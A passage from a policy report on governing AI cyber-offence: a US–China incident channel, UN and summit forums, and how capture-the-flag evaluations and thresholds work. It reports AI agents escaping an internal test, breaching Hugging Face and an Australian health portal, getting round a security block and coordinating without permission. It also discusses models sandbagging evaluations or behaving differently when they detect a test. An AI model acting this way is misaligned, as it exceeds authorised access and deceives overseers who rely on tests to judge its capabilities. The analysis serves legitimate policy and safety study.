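The most political question is what should trigger use of the channel. On the day of the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it. According to the Huxiu essay, the main dispute is over who decides that an incident seriously threatens national security. If each government decides alone, the United States could call every Chinese open-weight release a threat, or say nothing about an American test that went wrong. The essay argues that China wants reciprocal rules for this reason.

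A near miss at sea shows how hard the definition is. In the spring of 2026, according to a CNN story that Huxiu relays, a US intelligence analyst used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the resulting report wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces were already moving to board it when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped them. The essay suggests that this incident led to the channel, because CNN published its story two days before the New York talks, but it acknowledges that neither government has linked the two. The timing is weak evidence, since the presidents had talked about an AI dialogue in May. Still, a good trigger would have to cover this case, in which an AI error nearly caused a clash although no agent escaped and nobody broke into a computer.

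Little is known about the contacts. Bessent led on the American side, while Huxiu found no Chinese official who had publicly taken charge of the channel. Rudd understood by early October that the channel was already operating, but in November Bessent still said the two governments were establishing it. Officials may have exchanged telephone numbers and begun using them before anyone wrote the procedures. That would help in a slow-moving dispute between ministers, but a hospital under attack needs someone who can be reached at any hour and knows which laboratory to contact.

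### The first day of a hospital intrusion

Suppose an American laboratory tests AI agents for hacking ability over a weekend. A configuration error gives them internet access, and several enter the network of a hospital in Chengdu, where they copy staff passwords and overload a server. At eight on Monday morning, which is Sunday evening in Washington, nurses find they cannot open patient records.

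Without a channel, the hospital's technicians spend the morning looking at thousands of commands from rented servers in several countries, in a pattern that suggests an American model. By noon the case has reached national officials. They have read that the US National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos for offensive operations, so a deliberate American attack seems quite possible to them. The foreign ministry calls the US embassy, where nobody knows anything about it. The laboratory may not know either, since in July OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side about six days after its models had compromised Hugging Face. By Monday evening, the agents are still in the network, and officials in Beijing are discussing whether to accuse the United States in public or respond in kind.

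Suppose the two governments have a working channel, and the incidents that trigger its use include any suspected AI agent intrusion that interrupts medical care. At noon in China, a duty officer sends a written message to a counterpart in Washington. The message gives the time of the attack, the service affected, the addresses of the hostile servers and a short sample of the commands. The officer warns that patients may be in danger and asks the US government to find out who is running the agents and stop them.

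This message does not accuse anyone. It also leaves out the flaw the agents used, because another attacker could use it against other hospitals. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested cooperation could begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and a server address is a good example.

The American officer has to acknowledge the message within an hour, without admitting anything. The officer then passes the addresses to the large cloud companies and AI laboratories. By five in the afternoon in Chengdu, a night-shift engineer in California has matched one address to a running test and switched the test off. Two hours later the US government replies that a commercial test was responsible and has ended. The reply lists the stolen passwords and names an engineer whom the hospital can contact. The hospital can start resetting accounts that evening,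 and the follow-up over the next days consists mostly of exchanging logs.

Officials in Beijing might not believe the reply. A government caught spying would have good reason to blame a careless company, so a denial without evidence would do little to persuade them. Test logs that match the hospital's own records would be more convincing, though a sceptic could still suspect a forgery. The American government might also learn of the escape first, from the laboratory. It would then have to tell a rival embarrassing news before anyone in China had noticed the attack, and it would be strongly tempted to wait.

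The channel would help less if someone attacked an American hospital with a modified copy of Kimi K3, which Moonshot could not switch off. The Chinese government might not know who the attacker was. It could say it had not ordered the attack and offer police help. This could prevent retaliation against the wrong party, but the hospital would have to remove the intruder without Moonshot's help.

### The record of earlier hotlines

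The usual model for an incident channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. After slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 more dangerous, American and Soviet representatives signed an agreement in Geneva in June 1963, and the line opened that August. It carried encrypted written messages, although people called it the "red telephone". Written messages would suit an AI incident too, because server addresses are easy to get wrong over the telephone and translators need an exact text. Chris Lehane, who runs global policy at OpenAI, told CCTV News that he and others had discussed a similar basic mechanism for AI.

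American and Chinese officials have had less success with direct lines. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The two governments added a hotline for cybercrime cases in their 2015 cyber agreement. In February 2023, when American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Lim and Kok call the record patchy and say it is unclear how the new alert system would improve on it.

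Better equipment would not have helped in 1999 or 2023, because China did not want to talk. Both times the United States was calling after it had used force, and China had reason to think that taking the call would look like accepting an excuse. An American laboratory's intrusion into a Chinese hospital would put the two governments in much the same position. A duty to acknowledge a message, without commenting on who was at fault, might make answering easier. Regular use would probably help too, since a serious warning would be less of a political event if duty officers already exchanged minor technical ones every week.

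Another weakness of the Cold War comparison is that an AI incident may be harder to identify than a missile launch. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, sees the old contacts between Washington and Moscow as a useful precedent. But according to EconoTimes, he argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for reporting an AI incident and a common understanding of how to respond. One of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. For example, an agent that enters a government server by accident may look exactly like a spy.

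### Does the channel need trust, or companies?

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, gives the best argument for trying to set up the channel. He told Lim and Kok that the two countries would not need to trust each other first, only to admit that they share certain vulnerabilities. He thinks named contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help both governments establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He seems right that they could set up the channel without trusting each other first, but using it takes a little more trust, because officials who receive a denial must think it might be true.

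George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, expected little substance from the talks until the governments trusted each other, but he considered the New York meeting a success because they had agreed to keep talking. He thought they could discuss more sensitive subjects, such as distillation and the use of AI in weapons, at later meetings. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, agreed that the channel was an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but questioned whether anyone would use it effectively.

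Harjani also expected companies in both countries to keep pressing for an advantage, and Lim and Kok point out that the private sector has no part in the plan. Leaving it out is probably the more serious gap, because in the July intrusion the victim and the developer were both companies and had nearly all the evidence. A duty officer in Washington can pass on only what a laboratory has noticed and chosen to report.

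A case in Australia shows how slowly that information can travel. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. CCTV News, which describes the target as the data portal of a national health institute, reports that the agent hit a security block while collecting medical data and found a way round it. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September. Australia is an American ally, and the model did no known harm to patients, but a similar delay after an intrusion into a Chinese ministry could be dangerous.

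Domestic law could close part of this gap before the two governments finish their procedures. The US government could require laboratories to report an escaped agent within hours and to keep someone on call who can stop a test, and China could require the same of its laboratories. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that Washington might move slowly on cooperation and that California could try arrangements first. Several leading American laboratories are based in California, so a state reporting rule would cover them. However, the state is not part of the talks and could not operate the line to Beijing.

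## The United Nations and other multi-country AI forums

A channel between Washington and Beijing does little for a third country. Australia had no part in the US–China talks when an OpenAI agent got into its health statistics service in June 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion three months later, during the week of the UN General Assembly. Most governments are in a weaker position than Australia's. They have no leading developer to regulate and little money for defence, but attackers can still reach their hospitals and banks. Their best chance of influencing a safety boundary is in a larger forum, such as the United Nations, the AI summits, a coalition led mainly by European governments or a new organisation in Shanghai. By early December 2026, none of these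 had set a specific limit on what AI systems may do in cyberspace.

### The UN's panel and its dialogue

The General Assembly, where every UN member state has one vote, created two AI bodies in August 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs, has 40 experts who serve as individuals. It assesses evidence and leaves policy to governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting that is open to all member states and that companies and campaigners also attend.

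The panel has already covered AI cyber-offence in a September 2026 brief on AI agents, which described the Hugging Face intrusion, including the message board that OpenAI's agents had used to coordinate without permission. Governments without their own testing institutes could read an account by someone other than the companies involved. But the panel cannot enter a laboratory or demand its logs, so its knowledge of the next escape will depend on what the developer, the victim or a government chooses to release.

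The Dialogue has had less to do with hacking. At its launch in New York in September 2025, delegates discussed the social, economic and scientific effects of AI but not its military uses, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The first full session followed in Geneva in July 2026. Shortly before it, the digital-rights organisation Global Partners Digital called in *Drawing the Line* (2026) for red lines banning biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems built to manipulate people.

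Hacking is not on that list, so a delegate who supports "red lines" in Geneva may have quite different rules in mind from the scientists who signed the Beijing clause. The shared phrase makes support for a cyber boundary look broader than it is. The Dialogue can record where governments agree, but it cannot oblige them to act. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, thinks even this goes too far. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he singled out the Dialogue as a forum that maintains "a general atmosphere of fear".

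### The September meetings in New York

Leaders mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier. They talked mostly about control, accountability and fair access. The speeches are good evidence that leaders are concerned about AI, though only weak evidence that they agree, and the Assembly's resolutions on such matters do not bind states. The Assembly's work on norms for state hacking continues separately in a permanent body called the Global Mechanism.

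The Security Council can make decisions that bind states, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. On 23 September it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which chaired the Council that month, argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in cyber-attack, biology and chemistry, which would make it a matter of international security and so the Council's business.

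The Council heard from Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities and threats. This proposal is modest, but it would help a power company in a country with no AI industry, and governments could join without first admitting to anything.

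Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Cyber-attack is a much less promising candidate for such an agreement, because several governments run their own hacking operations, while hardly any defend biological weapons.

The governments disagreed about who should make rules. British foreign secretary Ed Miliband agreed with the company heads that the world could not leave the problem to them. He promised to put AI control at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. Kratsios replied for the United States that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

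China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel and criticised countries that form exclusive "small circles" in technology. Xinhua reports that he also called for better emergency response and cross-border coordination, and for firm action against terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs that misuse AI. His list of culprits, like the one in the London statement from IDAIS, left out states. Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue must be between governments and proceed by consensus (Xinhua). Consensus would let any one government block a limit on AI cyber-offence. In the Council, the United States, China and Russia can each block one with a veto.

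### Guterres's one-year deadline

At the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports.

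The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports only a brief mention of cyberspace, as one of several areas where AI can amplify risks. A testing regime would still have to cover cyber-attack skills, because they are among the main dangers developers already measure.

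Only member states can adopt a framework that the Secretary-General proposes. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, almost eleven months before the deadline, so he will not be in office then to press them. Models will also be much better at hacking by the deadline if progress continues at the rate AISI estimated in February.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

The AI summits are a looser series in which the host chooses the guests and the agenda. Britain held the first one at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as did the European Union. The declaration named cybersecurity as an area of particular concern but did not require anyone to test or withhold a model.

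At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen organisations that develop advanced AI agreed to publish risk assessments and safety frameworks, according to CFG's *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*. Such frameworks can set thresholds for hacking ability, such as OpenAI's Critical level, although OpenAI had published its first framework before the summit. CFG wanted the next summit to take up international thresholds like those in other dangerous industries.

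Instead, the summits moved away from safety. In Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a thriving industry. A year later, the Indian government called its event the AI Impact Summit. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Kratsios telling delegates there that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". Common Dreams reported that India's technology minister said there was a "huge consensus" on the closing declaration and hoped more than 80 countries would endorse it. A host that wants so many signatures has little reason to include a limit on AI cyber-attack capabilities, because some countries would refuse to accept it.

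The fifth summit is due in Geneva in 2027, according to a news report republished on the campaign site Czarnik for Senate. The AI agents that escaped in 2026 may have revived interest in safety by then, but the summit series still has no body with authority to check whether companies kept the promises they made in Seoul.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced AI models under human control, without waiting for every government to join. It began with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported that the number of countries had reached 26, not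 including the United States or China.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) opens with recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the signatories want mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. Others would have to write these rules, and most of the developers concerned are outside the signatories' jurisdiction.

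Seven weeks later, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies signed alongside governments. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, the tenth being Japan's Sakana AI.

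Neither count includes the United States, China, Google, Meta, Moonshot, Zhipu or DeepSeek. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion but did not sign.

The signatories' commitments on AI cyber-offence vary in strength:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to misuse in cyber-attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format.
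- Developers will disclose known risks and support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They will also maintain a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- Developers "acknowledge" the danger of removing safeguards, including by abliteration, a technique that alters a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. They do not promise to withhold the weights of any model.
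- All signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing information quickly about serious cyber incidents. They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and the July intrusion suggests that CeSIA was largely right. OpenAI and Hugging Face have now both signed the declaration. Its shutdown promise covers internal tests, which is an improvement, since OpenAI's models escaped from one. But a developer cannot use a shutdown switch until it knows something is wrong, and OpenAI was slow to notice the escape. The declaration does not specifically require developers to isolate such tests, and its section on alerts sets no deadline for warning a victim.

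The declaration may still be a useful basis for more specific promises. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Three days after the meeting, Britain and Norway announced closer cooperation on AI security and international governance in the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The next step for the larger group would be to agree on a test of cyber-attack skills and the score at which a delay is required. The existing network of government AI institutes could do some of this technical work.

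### The Shanghai organisation

China has promoted its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Guterres attended the ceremony. The United States did not join the organization.

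WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, and a treaty normally takes effect only after enough signatories ratify it. In September, Fu Cong spoke as if the organisation already existed and invited more countries to join. The signing is confirmed, but it does not show that WAICO has a working staff or a programme.

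WAICO's stated aims are general: to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's account of the agreement does not mention cyber-attacks or any power over developers. WAICO could still be a natural place to discuss open-weight releases, because the developers of the leading open-weight models are based in China, its host country. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the day of the signing. If members asked for notice before such a release, or for time to repair their networks first, the Chinese government would find the request harder to dismiss than the same one from the United States.

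### How the forums compare

Forums that include both the United States and China have said little specific about cyber-offence, and the more detailed texts lack both governments' signatures.

| Forum | Members | Do the US and China both take part? | Binding? | Cyber content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Members do not represent states | No | Brief on AI agents, including the Hugging Face case |
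| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states | Open to both; US officials criticise it | No | No specific limit; launch debate centred on social, economic and scientific effects |
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Yes | No | Speeches on control of AI; separate talks on state hacking |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Yes, each with a veto | Its decisions can be | September briefing on frontier AI risks |
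| AI summits | Guests of each host | Both signed at Bletchley | No | Concern about cybersecurity; company safety frameworks |
| Call for Control | 26 countries by 25 September | Neither | No | Cites exploited vulnerabilities; asks for mandatory tests |
| Paris Call | Nine governments, nine companies | Neither, though US companies signed | No | Evaluation of cyber misuse, shutdown and incident alerts |
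| WAICO | 29 founding states | China only | Founding treaty | None specific in its stated aims |

### Everyone, the willing or the two powers

Supporters of a universal UN process can point out that attacks cross borders. An attacker can download an open-weight model in one country, rent servers in another and rob a bank in a third, so a rule that many countries had not joined would leave attackers plenty of places to work from. Oweke argues in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global* that the present patchwork of standards can create cross-border harm and that a central coordinating mechanism could reduce that harm. A rule that every country had helped write would also be easier to defend against the charge that rich countries had imposed it.

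The UN's main weakness as a forum is that it would need American consent, which it does not have. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* says the Trump administration prefers to set standards in practice by exporting American technology. The UN also has few people who could test a frontier model. For this reason, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) recommended that a UN institution concentrate on norms and consensus and avoid technical regulation. That still seems sensible. For example, the UN could define a reportable AI incident without judging whether Kimi K3.1 Pro was safe to publish.

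A coalition can move faster and bring in companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although the US government did not, so a coalition can obtain promises from American developers without waiting for their government. It could also make these promises enforceable by requiring a safety test before a model is sold in any member country. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a stricter agreement, a treaty requiring audits of a developer's models, information security and governance once the developer uses more than a set amount of computing power.

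The coalition would still have difficulty with those who stay out. A market rule would give Moonshot a reason to take the test only if it wanted to sell in the signatory countries, and, like a ban, it would not control downloaded weights. Beijing may also see the coalition as one of the small circles that Fu criticised. Signatories could partly address this by publishing the test and inviting Chinese laboratories to take it on the same terms as American ones.

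The argument for a US–China deal is that these two governments have authority over nearly all the developers that matter. They could require isolated tests or delay a dangerous release, and only two parties would have to agree. Both also have reason to worry about their own laboratories. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and American models among those that acted outside the intended scope of safety tests in 2026. The paper set low expectations for the September summit but said that a modest channel could lay the foundation for more serious coordination.

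US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said in June that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but open to closer work on some cyber-related threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). A bilateral deal fits that position better than a UN framework does. But the two powers could protect their own interests first, for example by exempting their intelligence agencies, and then ask other countries to join an agreement they had no part in writing.

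Countries that build no frontier models would have the most to lose from such a bargain. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres, speaking in Barbados, pointed out that countries differ in their ability to deal with AI's dangers and said those exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. If an escaped American agent disabled a hospital in Bridgetown, nothing announced about the US–China channel would oblige either government to tell Barbados, which also has not signed the Paris Call.

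However, these countries may not want the strictest boundary. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants at the Bridgetown summit asked for shared regional pools of AI chips. An open-weight model may be the only capable model a small country can afford to run itself, so a ban on publishing such models could leave that country worse defended. Fu's support for open-source AI is likely to appeal to these governments for the same reason.

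An agreement between the United States and China on testing and release is probably still necessary, because no other group can restrain both countries' laboratories. In return for supporting it, exposed countries could ask for a prompt warning whenever an American or Chinese AI agent enters their networks, and for their own defenders to have access to a capable model before its weights become public. Neither request requires a country to have a frontier laboratory, and the UN could keep the list of contacts.

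## Testing models and verifying promises

A government could truthfully report that every model its companies sell falls below an agreed limit on hacking ability while its army secretly trains a stronger one. Countries that rely on a safety boundary therefore need to know both whether a particular model crosses it and whether the other government is keeping its promise. Testers can more or less settle the first question by examining the model, and government institutes already do this. The second requires finding models and computers that nobody has shown to a tester, and engineers have yet to build most of the technology for that.

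### How a cyber evaluation works

Many tests of hacking skill borrow the capture-the-flag format from human competitions. The tester sets up a small computer system with a known flaw and hides a string of characters, the flag, behind it. The model receives a written goal and some tools, usually a command line and a way to run short programs. It issues a command, gets the output and issues another. It passes if it submits the right string, which a computer can check without human judgement.

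Cyber ranges extend the format to a whole practice network. They also give partial credit, so even a model that rarely finishes gets an informative score.

The tester has to choose how many attempts the model gets, how many tokens it may use in each, the temperature (how much randomness to allow in its answers), and whether to leave the developer's safeguards on. A test with safeguards off measures roughly what an intelligence agency or a thief could do with the weights, while a test with them on measures what an ordinary customer could do. For an open-weight model, the test without safeguards is the one that matters, since any user can remove them.

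If the test tasks become public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and attackers can learn from them, but keeping the tasks secret means a rival country has to trust a test it cannot inspect. Canada's AI safety institute has argued for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding cyber datasets, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Two rivals could go a little further by each writing half the tasks and exchanging them after the test.

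### Joint testing by government institutes

Government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union already compare methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published its mission statement at its launch in San Francisco that November. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain has become its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

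China is not a member of the network, and joining would not be simple because the network is not an entirely neutral scientific body. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said that CAISI would use the network's discussions to advocate for American interests as well as for good measurement.

Britain led the cyber strand of the network's third and apparently latest joint exercise. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the results to July 2025, when the members met in Vancouver. The British, Australian and EU institutes ran the tests, and colleagues from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them. The United States does not appear among the participants, although the testers used CAISI's version of one set of tasks.

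The full account is in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The institutes tested two open-weight models, anonymised as Model E and Model F, on two public collections of capture-the-flag tasks. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier. Each model had ten attempts at each task, with a command line, Python and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then varied the settings, generally one at a time, to see which changed the score.

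The choice of tasks mattered most. In one set of baseline runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. Both models would have exceeded a 25% threshold on Intercode but fallen below it on Cybench, so an agreement that gives a percentage without naming the tasks has not set a limit. The models of 2026 are far stronger, but this problem does not depend on their ability.

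Larger budgets made little difference. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling its allowance produced almost no extra successes because it often repeated the same plan. Model F tended to give up early. The uncertainty in the scores shrank over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off, so the second five added little. The result for token budgets may not carry over to stronger models, which can make better use of a long run.

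Removing a tool did not reliably remove the ability it provided. When testers removed the Python tool but left the language installed, the agents ran Python through the command line instead, though this used many more tokens. A boundary that assumed a model was safe without a certain tool would therefore be easy to get round.

Faults in the test itself may have lowered the scores. In one Intercode task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. A better hacker could have worked around most of them, but they are still a problem if tests are used to license releases, because they make a model look safer than it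 is and a developer that wants to pass has no reason to report them.

The analysts divided up the work, and their findings do not entirely agree. Those who pooled all the runs in a statistical model found no significant effect from changing the instructions or removing a single tool. The separate analyses reported declines, such as a fall in Model E's Intercode score from 67.5% to 62% with instructions to reason in steps. Both findings can be right, since a difference of that size may be due to chance.

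The findings on temperature contradict each other more plainly. The full report finds that higher temperatures hurt Model E and barely affected Model F, whereas UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, reports the reverse. The summary probably swapped the labels. This is a small mistake among allies, but a similar one in a test that decided whether Moonshot could release a model could start a diplomatic argument.

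The exercise does not show how far two institutes' results would differ if each tested the same model from scratch, which is what Washington and Beijing would most need to know. The testers first ran a common baseline to check that their set-ups matched, then varied different settings. UK AISI also notes that the exercise covered few models and had limited statistical power, and says the aim was to improve methods, not to rank models.

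A limit on behaviour would be harder to test than a limit on skill. No flag shows whether an agent stayed within its authorised scope, so someone has to read the record of what it did. Singapore led another strand of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two AI models judged such records. One disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, usually because the model was more lenient. An agreement with a permission rule would still need human reviewers, at least for disputed cases, and the two countries would have to agree on who they were.

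In 2026 the network met again in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, which covers how to make results comparable and how to get the best performance out of a model. Members plan to address agents next. A rival government could adopt the guide without joining the network.

### Twelve successes in forty attempts

Suppose the United States and China agree to delay any model that succeeds in at least 25% of attempts at a defined set of attacks. A new model succeeds in 12 out of 40 attempts, or 30%. Because 40 attempts are only a sample, the model's underlying success rate could be higher or lower than that. The 95% interval, calculated by a standard method for proportions, runs from about 18% to 45%. This range includes the 25% threshold, so the test doesn't clearly show whether the model reaches it.

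The developer will say that nobody has proved a breach. A worried neighbour will say that nobody has proved the model safe. The agreement has to decide between them in advance, and the choice matters a good deal:

| Rule | Successes out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Release only if the whole interval is below 25% | 4 or fewer |
| Delay only if the whole interval is above 25% | 16 or more |
| Test inconclusive | 5 to 15 |

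The Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers, which suggests the first rule. That rule would hold back many models that are actually below the limit. More testing would reduce the number wrongly held back, but slowly. At a steady 30% success rate, the tester would need about 290 attempts before the lower end of the interval rose above 25%. That many attempts would be expensive on a range where each one takes many hours.

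The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. A tester learns more about general skill from forty different tasks than from ten attempts at each of four tasks, because a model that can solve one task will probably succeed at it repeatedly. This is why the network's statistical model grouped attempts by task.

An attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts really are independent, ten of them give about a 97% chance of at least one success. In the joint exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. All 45 would count as solved if one success in ten attempts were enough. The chance of success on a single attempt matters to a defender whose system locks after one failed intrusion, but a hospital that an agent can probe all night would care about the chance of at least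 one success over many attempts.

Suppose another institute tests the same model with a better debugging tool and clearer instructions, and the model succeeds 20 times out of 40. The interval becomes roughly 35% to 65%, which is clearly over the limit, even though the developer has not changed the model. Elicitation, the evaluators' term for searching for a model's best performance, never quite ends, because someone may later invent a better tool.

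A fixed kit of tools would let two countries compare their results, but it would understate what a determined attacker could get from the model. A free search, in which testers can use any tools they find, is more realistic but harder to repeat. It seems sensible to use the fixed kit to compare results and the free search to decide on release. The developer of a closed model can test again as tools improve and tighten access if the score rises. An open-weight model should have to pass by a wide margin the first time, because its developer can't tighten access after release.

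A low score may also be misleading because the model performed below its ability. Under a separate red line in the IDAIS Beijing statement, no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to cross the other lines. A developer might train a model to fail certain tests, or a model might behave differently once it detects that a network is artificial. Realistic tasks and access to the model's reasoning help, but they do not give the kind of certainty the signatories had in mind when they mentioned mathematical proofs.

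### Rivals as testers

Developers run most tests of their own models first, and outsiders test on terms the developers help to set. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets. That worry is reasonable up to a point, but test results that a company can suppress are of little use to a foreign government.

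Competitors could instead test each other, since they have the skill and no reason to be lenient. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to arranging this in 2026, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed that September. The draft agreement would have been legally binding, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the story. Each company would have searched the other's models for weaknesses and dangers through an API, the interface that paying software developers use. Both promised not to keep the other's data.

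The deal covered only models already on sale, so it would have missed the research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion and could not have delayed a release. Testing through an API also probably means testing with the safeguards on. Even so, the testing might have caught weaknesses that a company's own staff had overlooked.

According to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors, the two companies dropped a plan to test each other's models after lawyers had started on the contract, for reasons that remain unknown. Ehsan suggests two obstacles. A tester could use the answers it collects for distillation, and a written warning from a rival becomes evidence in court if the company releases the model anyway and somebody gets hurt. Elon Musk, who had raised a similar idea, said the liability "would be enormous". Ehsan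 concludes that mutual testing will not last unless a rule requires it of everyone, because a company that volunteers takes on a legal risk its competitors avoid.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in mid-September that OpenAI was still working with both competitors on safety steps. But if two companies in one city's industry, under one legal system, could not finish a contract about products already on the market, an exchange between Anthropic and Moonshot seems unlikely. Anthropic would be very unlikely to give official access to a company accused of copying its models. Having a public institute in each country test domestic developers' models with a shared method would avoid most of these problems, though each government would still have to believe the other's institute.

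### Can inspectors find a hidden model?

Anyone relying on the institute's result must first believe that it tested the right model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose running the test inside a protected area of a chip that executes only code both parties have approved. Neither party can read the other's secrets, and the chip can confirm that the weights under test match those in commercial use. They think simple versions should be available soon, but today's chips may not withstand an attack by a state.

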